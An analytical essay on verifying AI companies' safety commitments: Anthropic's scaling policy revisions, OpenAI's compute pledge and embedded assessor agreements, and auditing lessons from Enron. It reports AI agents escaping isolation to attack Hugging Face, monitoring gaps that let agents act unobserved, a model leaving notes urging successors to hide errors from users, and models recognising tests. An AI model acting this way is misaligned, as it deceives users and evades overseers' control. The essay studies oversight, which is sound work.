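Nobody can verify in advance that a promise will be kept, but some of what keeping it depends on can be checked. Suppose a builder promises to finish a roof by October. The homeowner can't observe whether he intends to, but she can partly check whether he is able to by finding out how many workers he has and what other jobs he has accepted. She has to wait until October to see whether he finishes. Conditional promises are even harder to verify. If the builder promises to come back after any storm that damages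 the roof, and no storm comes, she never learns whether he would have kept his word.

### The 2023 policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigned models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on American standards for handling dangerous biological materials. Models at higher levels needed stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic (2023) wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, calls this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

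The policy included details that someone with access could check. Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities each time its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, grew fourfold. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the warning threshold at one test and have four times as much effective compute at the next, which would still leave it below the dangerous level by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5.

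Anthropic did not follow its policy exactly. A 2024 review, included in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that staff had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Admitting small failures that outsiders would probably never have noticed is some evidence of honesty. But Anthropic also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin, so neither lapse would have broken the revised policy.

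Outsiders could learn less about Anthropic's ability to pause. In 2023 it promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause", but it was a private company and published few financial details. It disclosed more in its S-1, the document it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. It could probably afford to stop training for some months, especially since it could keep selling its existing models, but a pause of several years would be much harder to afford. Outsiders can't tell from either figure whether its leaders would be willing to pause.

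### From a pause to a conditional delay

Anthropic weakened parts of the policy before it changed the main promise. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered any sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal a model. It argued that few employees could do this and that the main dangers at that level did not depend on theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes the main promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

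Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, but it has not yet matched them.

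| Situation if Anthropic's safeguards fall short | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause training or delay release | Delay for as long as it believes the lead is significant |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause training or delay release | Delay until it matches them |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause training or delay release | No promise to delay |

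Competition puts the most pressure on safety in the third situation, where Anthropic now promises least. The second situation depends on evidence about other companies, of the kind Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to provide. If competitors made claims that Anthropic could verify, it would have to match their safeguards or delay. But Anthropic would decide for itself whether their evidence was strong enough.

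In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. The second reason was that governments had been slow to act. The third was that a company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, called its highest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible".

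These reasons rested on the argument that if a careful developer paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic had always said that the policy would evolve, but the pause was more than an aspiration. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause.

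### Whether an open change deserves trust

Anthropic's best defence is that it announced the change before the promise came due, which is better than continuing to make a promise it didn't expect to keep. It published the new version of the policy with its reasons and kept the old versions online. It says it considered defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but rejected this because it would undermine the policy's purpose. If Anthropic was right about competition, keeping the promise might also have made the world less safe, and few people would want it to do that just to be consistent.

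However, people wanted a promise to pause because they expected competition to tempt developers to continue. In 2023, Anthropic allowed for an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic also wrote, in a footnote on measuring risk, that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' systems pose risks anyway. This requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

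Anthropic also kept the benefits the pledge had brought it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says many recruits have joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. People who took a job partly because of the pledge to pause have reason to feel let down, even though Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy.

These arguments concern different qualities. Publishing the change is evidence that Anthropic describes its current policy honestly. It is also evidence that Anthropic will abandon a promise that is hard to keep if circumstances change, which bears on its integrity. A customer could therefore reasonably believe what Anthropic says about its present safeguards but give less weight to what it says it will do in 2028.

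### A delay that Anthropic had not promised

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when its policy did not require it to, and later that year it delayed a model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing it down. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's security and alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. *Anthropic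 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides when the safety work is finished. But Anthropic had already told investors in its S-1 in October that it had delayed a new model for more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. So even Tech Trenches, which is scornful of the announcement, believes that Anthropic delayed something.

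The delay is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sacrifice something for safety, but it is unclear how much they sacrificed. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although funds that track a stock index also had to buy them that day. And because Anthropic chose the timing, the delay is weak evidence of what it would do if a careless competitor were about to overtake it. Amodei adds that "we would stop" if the company no longer believed it could build AI safely, which is another promise whose condition only Anthropic can judge.

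### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would do the work.

OpenAI did not say how much computing power it had secured, so outsiders could not work out what the team was due, even though the figure looked easy to verify. The promise also covered a fixed amount, which would become a smaller share as the company grew. If OpenAI had secured 100 units, for example, the team would be due 20, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. If the company was using 500 units a year by the end, it could keep its promise while giving the team 1% of the total.

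In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His statement supports the report of a shortage but doesn't confirm the percentage. OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it.

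That August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This commitment is easier to meet than the original, since "safety efforts" could include routine product testing. The original four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time, but the team that was supposed to use the computing power no longer exists.

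Anthropic compares favorably with OpenAI here because it announced that it was changing its promise, whereas the public learned about OpenAI's reported shortfall from journalists and a departing employee.

### Grading 16 companies on their promises

Both companies and five others also made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and another nine companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments included testing systems before release, publicly reporting their limitations, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it.

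Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero in that area, so the other five averaged about 54%.

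The researchers could grade only public evidence, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, the same as a company with no security. Companies also have good reason to keep some security measures secret. The commitments were vague, so the researchers had to decide what counted as keeping them, and a different scoring guide might have produced different scores. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

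OpenAI's first place also shows how narrow such a record can be. The compute pledge was not one of the eight commitments, so OpenAI's reported failure to keep it did not affect its score.

Since then, companies have continued to make voluntary promises. In September 2026, several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Amodei, the accord advocates steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. The same month, Altman promised evaluators access to OpenAI. California law now penalises some broken safety promises.

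### Why anyone would keep a costly promise

People can have reason to believe a promise without knowing the promiser's motives. Let g be what a developer would gain by breaking its promise, c what it would lose if others found out, and q the probability that they would. A developer that cared only about its own interests would keep the promise if

qc > g.

Suppose that training through a required pause would gain a developer $2 billion, and that being discovered would cost it $5 billion in lost customers and staff. If the chance of discovery is 50%, breaking the promise costs $2.5 billion on average, so the developer keeps it. If the chance is 30%, the average cost falls to $1.5 billion and the developer breaks it. Verification can therefore make a promise more credible by raising the chance of discovery, even though it reveals nothing about intentions. Competition makes the promise less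 credible if it raises the gain from breaking it. With a gain of $4 billion, a 50% chance of discovery would no longer deter the developer.

A developer that can withdraw a promise may never need to break it, so there has to be a penalty for withdrawing it too. Anthropic faced criticism when it withdrew its pledge to pause, but there is little sign that customers left. By thezvi's figures, its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026.

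A pledge would be harder to withdraw if another body inside the company could veto the change. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has gained some powers, including the right to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. But under version 3.0 of the policy, the board approves changes and only has to consult the trust. Thezvi also reads the S-1 as letting Anthropic's founders overrule the trust if employees support them. Such a trust can slow a change or make it more embarrassing, but the people who made the pledge can still withdraw it.

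A record of kept promises helps most when keeping them took about as much sacrifice as the new one would. Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, and it published one in February 2026 and another, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. These are good signs of competence and diligence. But Anthropic set the goals and graded the results itself, and neither promise required it to fall behind a competitor.

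Anthropic's more expensive choices are better evidence about whether it would pause. Responding to criticism from Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, Amodei listed several, including a delay to a model called Mythos. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. The blogger thezvi accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these choices were costly, but suspects that other considerations forced several of them.

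### Turning a published policy into a legal statement

Outside enforcement can work even if a developer has poor motives and a short track record. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a company benefits from its "right" to be sued, because being open to lawsuits lets it make promises that others will believe.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies this idea to AI. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

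Suppose a developer's framework says that outside experts test whether each new model can assist with biological weapons before it is released. If the developer skips the tests for one model, it has violated SB 53, and if it then claims to have done them, it may have violated the law again. Without SB 53, a journalist who discovered this could embarrass the developer, but the state might have had no clear ground for a penalty. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers and violations, which makes these more likely to be discovered.

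SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, much as Anthropic did voluntarily with version 3.0. The law also leaves most of the framework's content to the developer, so a cautious company that promises a lot takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. The maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, is small for Anthropic, which took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.8 billion.

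Anthropic meets SB 53's requirements through its Frontier Compliance Framework rather than its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the legal duty to follow a published framework applies to the compliance framework. Calvin calls this framework weaker than the policy and says it contains nothing binding about models that Anthropic uses only internally. The policy may still have some legal force, because SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

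A law could go further and force a developer to pause whether or not it had promised to. According to Mathur, Amodei has proposed federal legislation that would let regulators block the training or release of a model if they judged the risks unacceptable. But Calvin objects that an earlier draft bill, which Anthropic shared with Congress, would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

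## Outside assessors inside OpenAI, 2026

Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions in its safety promises apply, but a developer could let outsiders judge instead. In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a developer with access to its non-public systems and staff. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November, but many AI safety researchers thought the terms fell well short of the promise.

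Outside testing was already common. OpenAI has supported it since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of deception and cyber attacks, among other things. Until recently, though, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A developer's staff may use a model long before the public does, and much of the risk depends on how the developer supervises the model.

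### Trusting the assessor

An outside assessment helps people who cannot check a developer's claims themselves, but only if they have reason to trust the assessor. The law firm in the earlier example put the probability that its translation company deleted documents on time at 0.6, and relied on an auditor who caught three false claims in four. That calculation assumed that the auditor was honest. Suppose instead that the auditor is honest with probability h, and otherwise approves whatever the company says. A false claim then passes with probability

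0.25h + (1 − h) = 1 − 0.75h,

and the probability that a claim is true, given that it passed, is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4(1 − 0.75h)).

If the auditor is certainly honest, this is 0.86, as before. If h is 0.8, it falls to 0.79, just below the 0.8 the firm needs before it sends its documents. To reach 0.8, the firm has to be at least 83% sure the auditor is honest. An honest auditor who lacked the skill to spot false claims would cause the same problem.

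The firm now has to judge the auditor as well as the translation company. The auditor may be easier to judge, since it can have a long record and nothing to gain from a favourable result, but may be harder to judge if the company picked it expecting leniency. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works about evaluating AI, proposes giving readers six kinds of information about an audit: the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the auditor's access to resources, the integrity of the process, and any review of the work.

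### The Hugging Face breach and two investigations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber attacks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

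Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Reading 70,000 messages or files at one minute each would take about 1,170 hours, and three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours between them.

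The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, points out that the tools evaluators use for this work need evaluating too. Readers of the report have to trust investigators who themselves had to trust software they knew made mistakes.

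METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each also sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the work lasted from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them and supplied their computers, which never left the building.

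The assessors found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents act without being monitored. This is good evidence that inside access is valuable, since someone testing only a finished model would probably never have seen the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

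### Promises in September and dismissals in October

On 12 September Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to give them employee-level access. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". Neither phrase has a fixed meaning, but an employee can usually read internal messages, talk to colleagues without asking permission and look into something odd in another team's project.

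GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that developers start with assessments of at least three subjects: how they monitor the agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It also recommended that the assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns.

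On 29 September OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes an OpenAI statement that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, "where we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls".

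That commitment is much easier to meet than Altman's, because an outside firm could assess a company's controls in a week without anything like an employee's access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, finds it plausible that OpenAI is meeting the accord. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, and sees this as a sign that the company is retreating from the pledge.

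In October OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the three later said they worried that OpenAI was backing away from embedded evaluation. NPR does not report why OpenAI fired them. Korbak knew well from his job what access evaluators had received, but he may also judge OpenAI harshly because it fired him. The dismissals alone are weak evidence about OpenAI's intentions, and the terms it offered a few weeks later are much better evidence.

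By then, on 5 November, METR had already published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR reports that it prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to using AI to build more powerful AI without human help. The assessment shows that an outside assessor could publish something worrying about Anthropic, but it doesn't show whether METR had the employee-level access that Anthropic had promised.

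### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a different task and different terms.

| Assessor | Task | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Covers agreed claims, models and periods |
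| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training, to find and correct faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later test its monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

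Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. Within the run that OpenAI selected, METR can set its own priorities, examine versions of the model saved during training, and see records of the behaviour that monitors flagged. The agreement on METR's second assessment was still preliminary.

Apollo Research has published the most detail about its terms with OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, they can see relevant code and data, the results of training runs, any reasoning the model wrote down, and the rewards it received. They can also question versions of the model from partway through training.

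OpenAI can withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo may not be able to tell why something was withheld. A training record might both expose a trade secret and embarrass the company, and only OpenAI would know whether it would have withheld a favourable record containing the same secret.

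The agreement treats redactions similarly. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Unlike METR and Redwood in the summer, Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency". Apollo could say, for example, that it found no deception but that redactions covered half the evidence. Readers still could not check the conclusion, but they would know to have less confidence in it.

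Information from OpenAI's staff comes under stricter rules. Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from talking to them unless it can establish the same fact independently or OpenAI formally attests that the information is correct. An attestation makes OpenAI answerable for what its employee said, and protects readers from rumours. But a company is least likely to confirm the statements that would damage it most. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

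### Apollo's four claims

OpenAI has argued that evaluation reports are most useful when they specify the claim being tested. Apollo's agreement specifies four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempt to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. These claims would fit easily into the kind of assurance case that Brundage and colleagues described in 2020.

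- **Training did not incentivise subversion.** The best evidence would be records of which outputs earned rewards. If a model scored higher when it concealed mistakes than when it admitted them, training encouraged concealment. Assessors could also compare versions of the model from before and after each stage of training.
- **Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.** Assessors would need to design tests of their own, give the model realistic opportunities to misbehave, and report how hard they tried.
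- **Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.** The evidence would be records of what models did while OpenAI's staff were using them, along with a list of any uses that nobody recorded.
- **Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.** Assessors could have a model carry out a deception they had planned, and see whether OpenAI's monitors flagged the reasoning that led to it.

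There is already some evidence on the first claim. In earlier joint work, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what a user asked for. According to UA.News, OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users. Both findings give Apollo reason to look closely, but neither proves that the training it will examine encouraged subversion.

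A single clear example would refute the second or third claim, while confirming either is much harder. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model attempts subversion in one session out of every 10,000. If the assessors carefully read 3,000 sessions chosen at random, their chance of seeing at least one attempt is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26.

They would need to read about 30,000 sessions to raise the chance to 95%. Automated monitors can cover far more sessions than people can, but then the third claim depends on how good the monitors are, and the summer's investigation found weaknesses in them.

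Another problem with the second claim is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026) notes that several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, have speculated in their written reasoning that they were being tested. Evaluators can allow for this while a model writes such thoughts down, but Apollo expects more capable models to be better at concealing them.

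The fourth claim therefore matters most to the other three. If subversive reasoning can go undetected, a model that passed every test and had a clean record of internal use might be aligned or might only be good at hiding its misalignment. Strong evidence from Apollo for the fourth claim would make the same results much more reassuring.

### How far the terms fall short of an employee's access

METR proposed in October that assessors would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

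Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's researchers can talk freely only to staff that OpenAI has approved, and they have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An employee with something awkward to report may well keep quiet under those conditions.

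It matters who chooses the staff to be interviewed. Suppose that five people in a department of 100 know about a serious problem, and the assessors interview 20 people. If the assessors choose the 20 at random, the chance that they meet at least one of the five is about 68%. If managers choose and want to hide the problem, the chance is zero. Even honest managers might reduce the chance by picking the people who know the project's official history best.

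OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and seek formal statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was providing deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

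OpenAI also has legitimate reasons for caution. The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. Hiring carries a similar risk, but OpenAI's employees do not usually work inside a competitor at the same time, whereas METR has assessed both OpenAI and Anthropic. The risk could justify strict rules about copying code or discussing it elsewhere, but it is a weaker reason for OpenAI to control which staff an assessor may question on its premises.

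In a post quoted by NPR, Korbak wrote that Altman had promised too much in September and that OpenAI now wanted to abandon the promise without drawing attention to it. The published terms support the first claim, because an assessor who can speak only to approved colleagues doesn't have an employee's access. They don't establish the second, because OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and could still widen them. Its next set of terms will be better evidence of what it intends.

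Two of the assessors have criticised the terms. Apollo called the agreement an ambitious first step, but EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo also considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. These complaints reflect badly on the pilot's scope, but they are also some evidence of the assessors' independence, since both organisations presumably want to work with OpenAI again.

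Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to sign. But the company was under some pressure. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an assessment justifies. At higher levels, auditors take less for granted, depend less on what the company tells them, and examine more of the company. The last column of the table is partly inferred from this principle.

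| Level | What auditors can assess | What readers still take on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | That the information supplied is accurate and complete, and that the rest of the company works as described |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more access to non-public information | Statements that the auditors could not check against records, though there are fewer of these |
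| AAL-3 | The company's systems and processes, with still fewer assumptions | That the company has not carried out a deception elaborate enough to fool the auditors |
| AAL-4 | All of this, with enough evidence to rule out any deception that would matter | Nothing that would change the main conclusions |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, because the necessary technology and organisations do not exist.

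The November agreements seem to fit best at AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2, though someone who gave more weight to the depth of access might place them higher. Apollo and METR can examine unreleased versions of models, training records and flagged behaviour, which is much more than outside testers usually see. But an AAL-2 audit would also look at risks across the whole company and rely less on the company's own statements. Apollo is examining selected models, often with information from staff OpenAI selected, and some of what it learns will need OpenAI's attestation before publication. Goodfire's work is hard to place on the scale because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers.

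Four AAL-1 assessments do not amount to one AAL-2 assessment if they all leave out the same things. Under the 2026 proposal, audits would cover deliberate misuse of AI, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction. OpenAI's first phase concentrates on unintended behaviour. All four of Apollo's claims could be true of a model that is easy to steal, or one that gives dangerous advice to anxious teenagers.

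The scale might be used to rate some of the people who devised it. Staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce helped write the proposal, though being listed as an author does not imply that a person or their organisation agrees with everything in it. Their experience probably made the proposal better informed, but their organisations would also get more work if developers adopted it.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

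A financial auditor with good access can still fail if it has too little independence. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the American energy company Enron and approved accounts that hid large debts and exaggerated its profits. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by almost $600 million. It filed for bankruptcy the next month.

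Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen therefore risked losing both sources of income if it challenged the accounts. In early 2001 an Andersen accounting specialist, Carl Bass, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen removed him from work on Enron's accounts.

Andersen as a whole had little to gain from this. Enron's $52 million was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the scandal destroyed almost the entire firm. By the test for costly promises, even a 1% chance of such a disaster should have deterred it. But the Houston partners who dealt with Enron depended on it far more than the firm did, and most of the loss fell on colleagues who had never worked on the account.

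A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, after the firm's staff destroyed documents about Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then the firm had given up auditing public companies and lost nearly all its staff.

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which bans auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit and makes independent board members responsible for hiring the auditor. Lead audit partners must rotate after five years. If someone on the audit team takes a senior financial job at the client, the firm must generally wait a year before auditing that client again.

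The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers, inspects and can punish the auditors of companies listed in the United States. It inspects the largest firms every year. A levy on public companies and brokers pays for most of the board's work, so it does not depend on fees from the firms it inspects. In 2023 its inspectors found that about 46% of the audits they reviewed had too little evidence for some part of the auditor's opinion. Inspectors often pick audits that look risky, so the share among all audits was probably lower. Even so, auditors still needed checking after two decades of oversight.

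### Who pays AI assessors and who checks them

METR investigated the Hugging Face attack unpaid. It has generally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest that Andersen had, but METR could still have reason to avoid offending OpenAI. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and an evaluator has little to evaluate if none of them give it access.

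The other assessors have different ties to OpenAI. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose. It had already worked with OpenAI on training meant to prevent deception, so it knows the company's methods well but may find it awkward to criticise work it helped with. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners would have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI if a later offer were possible.

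OpenAI's announcement includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that terms of engagement be standardized so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. The November agreements fall well short of this, because each assessor has its own terms and OpenAI can in many cases approve individual team members. A developer with that right can keep out someone like Bass from the start, whereas Enron had to complain about him after he raised objections.

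They also call for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, which an independent body could use to appoint an auditor for each of them. An auditor would then have less to lose by reporting bad news. The body would need to be competent and resist pressure from the developers whose money it spends, so it would need outside supervision too.

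Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. People would still need to trust somebody, but a supervisor can catch patterns that a single client would miss, such as an auditor never failing a company it audits.

The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have required anyone carrying out an AI audit under state law to enrol with a state agency first, and would have let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Enrolment identifies auditors to customers, but incompetent auditors can enrol as easily as good ones unless someone tests their work.

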